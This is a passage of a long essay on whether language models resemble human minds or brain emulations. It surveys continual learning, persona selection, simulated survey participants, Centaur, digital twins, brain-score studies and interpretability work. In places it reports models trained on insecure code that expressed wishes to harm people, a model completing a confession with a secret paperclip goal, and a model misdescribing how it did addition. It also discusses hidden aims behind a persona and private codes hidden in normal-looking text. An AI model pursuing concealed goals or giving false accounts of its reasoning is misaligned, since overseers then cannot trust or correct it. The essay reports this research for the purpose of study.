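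Sutton's claim about prediction seems too strong. A base model assigns probabilities to everything in a document, including the reply to a question and the result of an experiment, so it does predict some events, at least as people report them. His claim about goals depends on his definition. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* pointed out that an intelligent servant can pursue someone else's goals. Such a servant would still be very unlike an em, which would have its original's ambitions and grudges whether or not they were useful to its employer.

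Sutton's strongest point is that language models don't learn after training, and he returned to it in a later podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He said language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and stressed that their parameters never change while people use them. Javed, his former student, argued that the world is far more complicated than any mind in it, so a mind has to keep adjusting to whichever part it is in. The two have a commercial interest in the question because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that do this.

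Byrnes makes a technical argument for this complaint in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. His example is a program that starts out bad at an Atari game and improves over a million rounds by changing its own parameters. Engineers train a transformer to predict the program's moves throughout this process, then freeze the transformer's parameters. The frozen transformer may copy a beginner or an expert well, but to copy the improvement itself, it would have to reproduce, in its temporary activity alone, what the program did through a million rounds of permanent changes. A computer with unlimited power could search all possible programs until it found the learning program, but transformer training can only find the fixed network that comes closest to it.

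Byrnes expects a language model to imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not Joe spending years creating a field that nobody has written about. He proposed training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, and then giving it the textbooks to read. He predicts that it would fail at any problem that goes beyond the textbooks, because the later ideas build on the earlier ones and the model would have to reconstruct them all in a single pass through its layers, every time it produced a token. A human student can build up the ideas over weeks, because her brain changes as she learns.

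Commenters replied that the model could write itself notes explaining each idea more simply, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write notes that work. Byrnes answered that notes only add more textbook, which the model reads with the same unchanged parameters. Nobody has run the experiment. His argument is convincing for imitation alone over long periods, but it doesn't cover systems that keep training. When a commenter suggested repeatedly retraining a model on what it had worked out, he replied that the learning would then come from the retraining program. He does not claim that language models can't reach superintelligence.

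According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever see the problem as a major bottleneck, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it may be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. Hanson's em scenario assumes that ems can learn a job, since employers train one em and then copy it a million times.

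### Culture without a mind

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks it is a mistake to compare large language models to minds. In a 2025 article in *Science*, she, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued that large AI models are a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others have found out. A market price, for example, summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but nobody thinks the price has beliefs. Gopnik had earlier compared asking whether a language model is intelligent to asking whether a university library is.

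The two-author example suits this view well, because a prediction of 82 percent summarises two people's habits, much as betting odds summarise gamblers' opinions. On this account, a model's answers look humanlike because the model passes on the human thought that went into them. But a model can solve olympiad problems that aren't in its training text, whereas a library can't solve problems that aren't in its books. Markets produce new information in the form of prices, but not by working through a proof. A technology can also be a mind, as an em would be. Gopnik and her colleagues make a better case about where the content comes from than about what the network does with it. If models mostly pass on what people have worked out, they should do badly on subjects that nobody has written about. Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would also test this.

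### Choosing a character

In *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah combine the simulator view with an account of what happens after pretraining. They propose that a network learns many characters from its text, including real people, people in novels and robots in films, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They expect the Assistant's traits to explain most of what users see. They credit the idea to others, including janus.

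In their account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. If developers train a model to give a certain answer to a certain request, the Assistant becomes more like the sort of character who would answer that way. The reasoning is the same as in the two-author example, with characters in place of authors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are 999 to 1 that the Assistant is a careful programmer rather than a saboteur. The careful programmer puts an unrequested security hole in 1% of programs, and the saboteur does so in 60%. Each training example with such a hole multiplies the odds of the saboteur by 60, so after two examples the odds are 3.6 to 1 in favor of the saboteur. If the user had asked for the hole, perhaps for a class on security, both characters would supply it and the odds would not change.

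Experiments have found that narrow training can change a model's behavior more broadly, and that a model can learn to play a character from a description alone. Models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also began to express a wish to harm people. This mostly did not happen when users in the training data asked for insecure code. A model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states, as a person in the nineteenth century might have. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on text stating that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When users told the model to be Pangolin, it replied in German, though its training had included no examples of this.

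Everyday behaviour also fits the idea. Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. While running a vending machine business, it told a customer that it would deliver in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, acknowledges that some of the resemblance to people comes from training Claude to be warm and conversational. That training hardly explains the claim about the blazer, since no developer would reward a chatbot for saying it owned one. Researchers have also found that many of the internal patterns a network uses for characters in its text are active when it writes as the Assistant.

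If this is right, it supports claim 3 for the character that users meet, but leaves open whether the claim holds for the network behind it. It also makes the humanlike part more adjustable than an em would be. A brain scan copies one existing person, whereas developers can choose among the characters the network can play and add new ones. Marks and colleagues recommend writing stories about admirable AIs for the training text, because the Assistant also draws on fictional machines, many of them murderous. Claude Opus 4, given the opening words of a confession, completed it with a secret goal of making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

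### What would count against it

Some model behaviour looks unlike anything a character would do. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered no, then yes, and then apologised. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to poor execution. A novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too, but they are still characters. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its supporters can count humanlike behaviour as evidence for it and attribute odd behaviour to poor execution.

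The rival view is that the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only as a mask. People often picture such a network as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. This possibility matters to arguments about safety. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They find that most arguments to the contrary involve a subroutine inside the imitator.

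Some evidence counts against a strong version of the mask. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. If the network had a hidden agenda, it might have shown more of it there. But Marks and colleagues also report a result that counts against the idea that post-training leaves a pure predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised to pose a harmless probability question if a coin landed heads, and to request a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model, which had to continue it, gave "heads" a probability of 88 percent and "tails" 1 percent. Over many versions of the test, the base model usually stayed near 50 percent. The Assistant's preferences had apparently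 spread into text that the Assistant wasn't writing. This could mean that the network has taken on the Assistant's wishes as its own, or only that the Assistant's traits leak into everything it writes.

A goal that stayed the same while the characters changed would be much clearer evidence against the theory. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users in conversation. It might learn to switch personality whenever a user seems bored, so that the system as a whole pursues the goal of keeping users talking even though none of its characters has that goal. Researchers would have to compare behaviour across many characters to find such a goal, because each conversation might look ordinary. Text that looked like normal speech but served as a private code would also count against the theory. So would training examples that changed a model's behaviour in the same way whether or not the surrounding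 request gave an innocent reason for them.

Researchers can also look for internal patterns that post-training creates from scratch. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, these made up less than 1 percent of the total, but the true share could be higher because patterns inherited from pretraining may be easier to recognise. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier post-training would leave more room for goals that don't belong to any character. Programs have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning without seeing any human games, so a system can acquire goal-directed behaviour without a human character. Developers expanded post-training substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not noticed their theory becoming a worse guide, though they say this is an impression and they did not measure it.

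## Experiments that use models as stand-ins for people

A network that has learned to play many characters may also be able to play real people. Social scientists test this by asking a model the same questions they ask people and comparing the answers. The model's answers may match people's on average, and they may also match the whole spread of opinion. The closest match is individual, where the model plays a particular person and gives the same answers that person gives. An em of that person would have to pass this last test, and ems of a thousand people would automatically match the group's average and spread. A model can do well on averages, and even on spread, without any information about that person.

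### Homo silicus

In 2023, the economist John Horton introduced the name *Homo silicus* for a language model that stands in for a person in an economics experiment. The name plays on *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. His first tests used versions of GPT-3. Horton, Filippas and Manning repeated and extended these tests with newer models in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2026).

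Horton and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a question from a 1986 survey by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. In the question, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. About 82 percent of the people surveyed called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as characters with six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and asked about four price rises, repeating each combination 100 times. GPT-4 rated larger rises as less fair, and its left-leaning characters always condemned the rise to $20. The 1986 survey didn't record participants' politics, so its results can't show whether each character answered like people with the same outlook. But GPT-4 seems to have given something like the typical view of each group, with very little of the variety inside it. In about half of the combinations all 100 answers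 were identical, which would be very unlikely among 100 real people with the same outlook.

The shovel question is also famous, so GPT-4's training data probably included discussions of it. Horton and colleagues translated it into ten languages and had GPT-4 write new versions, such as one about a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday. The pattern held, which makes recall of one study an unlikely explanation. GPT-4 could still have learned from political commentary that socialists dislike price rises, but this matters less for their purpose, because they treat simulation as a cheap way to try out a study before running it on people, and say that experiments on people must still confirm the results. The choice of model also matters, since some of the models they tested strongly preferred whichever budget the question presented as the status quo, as people do, and others barely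 did.

### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a model on people's choices instead of describing people to it. *Nature* published the final version in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. The researchers built a dataset, Psych-101, by writing out 160 psychology experiments as plain text. It covers 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between options such as slot machines and learn which pays better. The researchers took Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained an add-on with 0.15 percent as many parameters. They applied the usual prediction penalty only to the words that recorded a person's choice.

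Centaur's average penalty on participants held out of training was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person actually made, while the others gave it 56 or 57 percent. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed a familiar task, for instance by replacing the spaceships in the story with magic carpets or adding a third slot machine.

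In these tests, Centaur saw all of a participant's earlier choices and predicted only the next one. This is easier than simulating a whole session, because the model's mistakes don't carry over into later predictions. Binz and colleagues also tried the harder test. In a task that separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was last rewarded, Centaur's simulated sessions included planners, repeaters and mixtures of the two, as the human sessions did. This is evidence that Centaur can reproduce variation between people on that task. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on three tasks and found that its simulated sessions differed systematically from human ones, although it predicted single choices well.

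Supporters are more positive. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data generated by models like Centaur as often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports experiments on 25 simulated Centaur participants at a time, and reports that the resulting theories can carry over to people. But the theories were scored on the share of participants choosing each option, so this is again a test of averages.

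Other critics doubt that Centaur does the tasks at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for the four tasks on which it did best with an order to answer J every time. A human participant would have pressed J, but Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices and still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of past choices, it beat those models on two. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat themselves. Its accuracy did fall in every condition, so it was using some of the removed information.

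Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this more widely. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, then kept the sentences but blanked out what participants had seen and the results they got. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7 percent of what the models had learned and pushed them below chance, so past choices alone can't explain the scores. But a model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size, matched Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. On eighteen unfamiliar experiments, only three of the fourteen did better than the best model without the extra training. Oh and Gobet therefore use such models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, not as theories of how people think.

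The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and colleagues tested whether Centaur has human limits. They found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A news report in Science (2025) said that it recalled far too many digits and responded superhumanly fast. This seems the most telling result for claim 3, that the models think in humanlike ways. People forget long strings of digits because of how their memory works, and an em would forget them for the same reason. A transformer can look back at every digit in its input, so it has to learn human forgetting as an extra fact about people.

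Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call inferring a human process from a human result the "ascription fallacy". On the planning task, they found that other language models, given only information about how the task works, fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. A similar fit doesn't show that the method is the same, just as a pocket calculator and a schoolchild can reach the same answer in different ways. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. That fairly describes what the training rewards, but it doesn't prove that none of Centaur's processes match people's.

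### Telling one person from another

A digital twin is a language model set up to answer as one particular real person would, usually by putting facts about the person into the prompt. Twins can be scored on accuracy or correlation. Suppose four people rate their sense of control over their lives from 1 to 7, and researchers make three sets of twins for them. Accuracy in the table is 1 − (average error / 6), where 6 is the width of the scale. Correlation measures whether people with higher ratings have twins with higher ratings.

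| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average | Standard deviation | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1.58 | – | – |
| Flat twins | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 | none |
| Shuffled twins | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Shifted twins | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.83 | 1 |

The flat twins match the average exactly and have an accuracy of 0.75, even though their answers are the same for everyone. The shuffled twins match both the average and the spread, but Ben, who feels little control, is paired with the twin that reports the most control. The shifted twins put everyone in the right order but get the average wrong.

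Let *ȳ* and *s*ᵧ be the average and standard deviation of the people's answers, *m̄* and *s*ₘ those of the twins' answers, and *r* the correlation. The average squared error is then

(*m̄* − *ȳ*)² + (*s*ₘ − *s*ᵧ)² + 2*s*ₘ*s*ᵧ(1 − *r*)

which adds up an error in the average, an error in the spread, and an error from giving answers to the wrong people. For the shuffled twins, the whole error of 5 comes from the last term.

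The formula also shows why a twin might vary too little. For a given *r*, the error is smallest when *s*ₘ = *r* *s*ᵧ, so if the correlation is 0.2, the best guesses vary only a fifth as much as people do. This is the same hedging as in the two-author example, and an em of Ben would have no reason to do it.

### Two hours of interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave models far more information about each person. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on society. The participants also took the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances), a personality test, five economic games for real money and five published experiments. Two weeks later they answered again, so the researchers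 could measure how consistent each person's answers were. In the latest version of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, was asked to answer 150 survey questions as each person.

| Source of the answer | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
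| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a model's score by people's own consistency. The interview method gets 87 percent on this scale, but giving everyone the most common answer would get 75 percent. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer's score and the person's own consistency a method closes. The interview closes half of the gap, the interview and survey together close two thirds, and the demographic facts close about a twentieth. So a long interview captures a good deal about a particular person.

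A model can, however, predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. If a woman gives one answer to a question four times in five and another answer otherwise, two of her own answers agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a forecaster who always names the more likely answer is right 80 percent of the time. A perfect em would vary its answers as she does, so it would match hers only 68 percent of the time. A model could therefore match or beat the em's score without being anything like her inside.

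Park and colleagues also looked at where the model got its answers. The interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being in school, the model can guess that she has no supervisor at work. When the researchers randomly removed 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1 percent. When they used bullet-point summaries without the person's own wording, it was 68.7 percent. Most of the gain apparently comes from a modest number of facts combined with general knowledge about people.

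The model did worse at predicting how people played the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The two-hour interviews, in which people described themselves, did not help the model predict how they would share money. The simulated players leaned towards the choice that earned them most, while an em of a generous person would presumably stay generous.

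### The digital-twin mega-study

In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues published Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building digital twins of people. More than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and reactions to well-known experiments. Twins built from the data matched held-out answers with 72 percent accuracy, which is 88 percent of the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again. Nobody had yet checked how accurate a model would be without the personal data.

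Peng, Gui and colleagues, including Toubia, ran this check in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They tested 1,784 of the same people in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or to apply for a job. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with one person's earlier answers in the prompt. The twins scored 0.748 on the accuracy measure from the worked example, compared with 0.746 for twins given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for GPT-4.1 with no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers.

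Correlation separated the methods better, averaging 0.197 for the full twins, 0.145 for the demographic ones and 0.080 with no personal information. The personal data helped to rank people, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between them. The simulated averages also missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people.

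Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them differently. As Peng and colleagues point out, their interview study correlated answers across questions for each person. Most people rate the same traits higher than others, so a profile of the average person will resemble nearly everyone's. In the current version, predictions from demographic facts alone have a correlation of 0.73 with people's personality scores, but their error is no smaller than that of predicting the average for everybody.

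The survey gains in the interview study are still real, and the two studies' results are compatible. The interviews covered religion, work and politics, which are also topics in the General Social Survey, whereas many of the mega-study's questions were new and further from anything the participants had already answered. Twins seem to do best on questions close to what they have already been told. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but these newer models did not fix the problem. The team's best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT.

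The mega-study also found apparent leakage, where a model answers from material in its training data. People tend to keep whichever option someone has selected for them in advance. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a newly designed one. Training data is much more likely to contain an experiment's published result than one participant's private answers, so leakage inflates a model's measured accuracy somewhat more for averages than for individuals.

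### Less variety than people

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were also closer to those GPT-4.1 gave without any personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to copy.

The problem persists in at least one leading 2026 model. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only demographic facts, the standard deviation of its answers was 70 percent of the human one. With interviews and surveys, it rose to 87 percent. GPT-4o, an older model, had shown little narrowing with demographic facts alone, so progress has not been steady. Training an open-weight model on other participants' answers reduced the distortions further but did not remove them.

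Simulated people are also too consistent. The average strength of correlation between pairs of survey attitudes was 0.12 among the participants, 0.36 among their demographic stand-ins, and 0.21 among stand-ins based on the full interviews and surveys. Real people often combine opinions that don't usually go together, and an em would copy an individual's odd combinations too.

### A model of one user

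In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the essayist Gwern Branwen proposed a different use for twins. Each person would have a language model that emulates their values and preferences "in the spirit of uploading", works on their behalf and screens their messages for scams. It would keep training on its owner's text and corrections, which answers the complaint that language models stop learning once people start using them. He suggested designing for a cost of more than $1,000 a month.

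Branwen defines a person as a personality with values and preferences, leaving out autobiographical memories and even the brain. A twin that couldn't recall its owner's childhood might still be a good enough copy by that definition, though it would be only a partial copy by the standard of an em. Branwen also wants the twin to do its owner's work better than the owner would, which is more a goal for an assistant than for an emulation.

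He complains that GPT-3 imitated him better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, even though the later model is far more capable and had millions more words of his writing available to it. He blames post-training, which gives every user the same assistant. This is one man's impression, but Oh and Gobet cite Binz and colleagues, who found in 2026 that post-training makes many kinds of models match human behaviour less well. If so, the most capable assistants may be a poor starting point for imitating people.

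Branwen's planned prototype is a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters, trained on about a gigabyte of his own text, including more than a million chat messages. He would test how well it predicts recent comments held out of training, and whether it can turn a one-sentence topic into an essay he would publish unchanged. Both tests measure how well the model imitates a specific person, but they only cover his writing. In the interview study, people's accounts of themselves did not help predict what they did with money, and a twin trained on essays could have the same weakness. Branwen's remedy is to have the twin query its owner whenever it is uncertain and then train on the reply. That should work for decisions that come up often, provided the twin can detect when its predictions are unreliable.

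## Comparisons with brains and studies of model internals

A digital twin can match a person's answers without reaching them as the person did, so behavioural tests can't settle claim 3, that language models think in humanlike ways. Researchers can also study what happens inside a model. Neuroscientists compare its internal activity with recordings from human brains. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute, change part of the model's activity and see how its answer changes. An accurate em would pass either kind of test almost by definition.

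### Scoring a model against a brain

While someone reads a sentence in a brain scanner, the scanner records activity in thousands of voxels, which are small blocks of brain tissue. Researchers give the same sentence to a language model and record its activations, the numbers its units produce as they process the text. No unit corresponds to any particular voxel, so researchers fit a weighted sum of many units to each voxel. If **x**ᵢ is the list of activations for sentence *i* and *y*ᵢ is the voxel's response, they choose the weights **w** that minimise

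Σ (*y*ᵢ − **w**·**x**ᵢ)² + λ|**w**|²

The λ term penalises large weights to keep the regression from fitting noise. Researchers then predict the voxel's response to sentences they left out of the fitting, and calculate the correlation *r* between predicted and actual responses.

Even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings are noisy. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling *c* by predicting one person's responses from other people's, and report the model's correlation *r* as a fraction of it, *r*/*c*. If a model reaches 0.2 and other people's brains reach 0.4, the model scores 0.5. A model that scores 1 predicts a person's brain activity as well as other people's brains do. It could do this without working like a brain, because the regression can select and reweight whichever activations are useful.

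In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models this way. The best came close to the ceiling on some recordings, and models that were better at predicting the next word generally scored higher. This suggested that language models would continue to become more like brains as they improved.

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), including Schrimpf, tested this on eight open-weight models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, each saved at 34 points during training on 300 billion tokens. They compared the models with the brain's language network, a set of mostly left-sided regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. They used the same contrast to identify language units in the models.

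The brain score barely moved for the first 128 million tokens. It then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and stayed roughly level for the rest of training. It followed the models' grammar test results much more closely than their results on tests of world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving long after the brain score had leveled off.

The models' match with human reading behaviour weakened as they overtook people at predicting text. The reading data came from an earlier experiment in which 180 people read stories one word at a time at their own pace. People tend to slow down at words they don't expect, and early in training, the models' prediction loss was high on the same words that slowed readers down. A model trained on enough text can predict an obscure surname that would surprise a reader, which fits Yudkowsky's argument that the training task demands more than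 being human does.

These models are small by current standards, and results for larger ones could differ. According to Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?*, AlKhamissi told an interviewer that models' similarity to the brain is "probably" still improving, but that his field isn't sure.

A high score against the language network is also only weak evidence for claim 3. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that people whose brain damage is confined to this network lose their command of language but can still do arithmetic, reason and work out what other people are thinking. Most of what claim 3 covers therefore happens in other brain regions, and the team suggests comparing models with those too.

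### Shared text or shared processing

Critics of brain scores object that the model and the brain are responding to the same text, so anything that varies in the text can produce a correlation between them. For example, if a voxel becomes more active as a passage goes on, a network that only encoded each word's position in the passage would predict that voxel well without understanding the text.

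AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the choice of test data strongly affects how closely language models appear to resemble brains. One of their datasets contains passages on 24 topics. When they held out whole topics for testing, instead of letting sentences from one passage appear in both the training and test data, the trained models' scores halved. Untrained networks with random parameters still scored about half as well as the trained ones. The best untrained networks combined information across several words, so part of the resemblance to brains seems to come from little more than some memory of the sentence so far.

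The other half of the score does come from training. Some experiments test the match between models and brains by intervening instead of fitting curves. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes work on 18 models in which switching off the language units damaged performance on language tests far more than switching off random units. It also describes researchers who used a GPT-based model to choose sentences that should excite or quieten the language network. The sentences had the predicted effects in people whose data had not been used to fit the model. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that models trained to lose the information that predicts brain recordings, while keeping their general ability to model language, did worse on linguistic tasks than matched controls.

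These results make it hard to dismiss the match as an accident of the regression, but they don't show that models and brains use the same method. According to the review, how strongly the language network responds to a sentence depends mostly on how surprising and how well-formed the sentence is. A model and a brain could both detect surprising or ungrammatical sentences through very different computations. Removing brain-related information from a model may just remove grammatical information that any competent reader needs. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) claimed only that there is some correspondence, not a one-to-one match. It pointed out that models also learn things outside ordinary human language skills, such as predicting where a line of text will break.

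### How a model adds

Brain scores can't show the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable stand-in for the network out of features, patterns of activity that each respond to something recognisable. They then mapped which features influenced which others.

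When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One path estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is around 92. The other path determined only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but if the estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

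When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as taught in schools. The traced circuit did not use this method. The mismatch is less strange given that the model learned to add by predicting the answers to sums and learned to explain addition by predicting people's explanations. Pretraining rewards both skills without requiring them to agree.

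People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the addition result with choice blindness, in which people confidently explain a choice they did not make. A wrong explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model is unlike a person. The model's method of adding is better evidence, because a brain emulation of someone who adds by carrying the one would add the same way.

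### A workspace of unspoken words

Some of Anthropic's later work found a more humanlike organisation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something like the shared workspace described by global workspace theory, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The theory holds that the brain does most of its processing in specialised systems outside awareness, and that a small amount of information enters a workspace that many systems can read. People can then report that information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

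At each layer, a transformer holds a long list of numbers, or vector, for every token. Call this vector *h*, and let *g* be the vector at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The model converts *g* into a score for every word it might produce. The researchers measured how small changes in *h* affect *g*, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

*J* = average of ∂*g*/∂*h*

They then multiplied *h* by *J* and converted the result into word scores, as the model would at its last layer. This produces a ranked list of the words that *h* tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging picks out concepts that the model could talk about in many contexts, not just those that affect the next word of one text. The team called the method the Jacobian lens and used the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that it picks out.

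The researchers asked the model to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then replaced the "spider" part of the vector with "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The table includes this swap and others.

| Task | Swap inside the model | Usual output | Output after the swap |
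|---|---|---|---|
| Count the legs of the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Finish a couplet whose first line ends in "night" | fight → light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Give the length of a line in characters | forties → sixties | 46 | 65 |
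| Continue the text with line breaks at the right width | forties → sixties | Correct breaks | No change |

On 50 questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps made the expected new answer rank first 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. One swap could also affect many kinds of question. Exchanging France for China changed the capital, language and continent the model gave. The method was less reliable across a wider set of countries, months, animals and numbers, where it worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was applied at double strength.

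In the Spanish and line-length rows, the model uses the same information in two ways. It needs the J-space to name the language or reason about it, but not to keep writing in it. People are similar in this respect, since a fluent speaker doesn't have to think "this is Spanish" before each word. But what the model does automatically can be very unlike what people do. Few readers keep a running count of the characters in a line, a skill that the 2023 paper singled out as foreign to human language.

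When the researchers suppressed the J-space across many layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge grammar and classify the sentiment of a text. Performance on maths problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, just as pencil and paper help a person. When the researchers told the model to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in its internal activity more often than when they gave no instruction, as happens when someone tries not to think of a white bear.

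In the same experiments, as Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers. This is compatible with the addition circuit, because a model could work out each step by an unfamiliar method and still take the steps in the usual order, which the problem more or less dictates.

The team also compared a base model with its post-trained version. Both read a message in which a user said they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and their pain was gone. Partway through the message, the lens showed "pain" and "feels" in the base model, but "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the post-trained one. This fits the idea that post-training selects a character, and it suggests that the Assistant reuses mechanisms learned in pretraining.

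Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of workspace theory, called the finding a landmark. They aren't neutral judges, because the result favours their theory and Anthropic invited their comments (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They also listed differences. Loops between brain regions sustain a thought in a person, whereas a transformer can loop only by reading its own output. Human working memory holds three or four items, while the lens finds about 25 active words at once. But many of those words belong to a single idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and one or two in any layer.

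A more basic limitation of the lens as evidence for claim 3 is that it can only detect concepts that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary, so whatever it finds will look human. It would miss a concept that no human language has a word for. The swaps are good evidence that human concepts play a causal role in the model, but the J-space never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation in a layer's activity, which leaves most of that activity unexplained. Outsiders can try the method, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

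### Emotion concepts

Another Anthropic team asked whether concepts of emotion affect what a model chooses. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the model's activity over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average for all emotions. The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotional words. For example, changing only the dose in a message about a painkiller changed how strongly the vectors were active.

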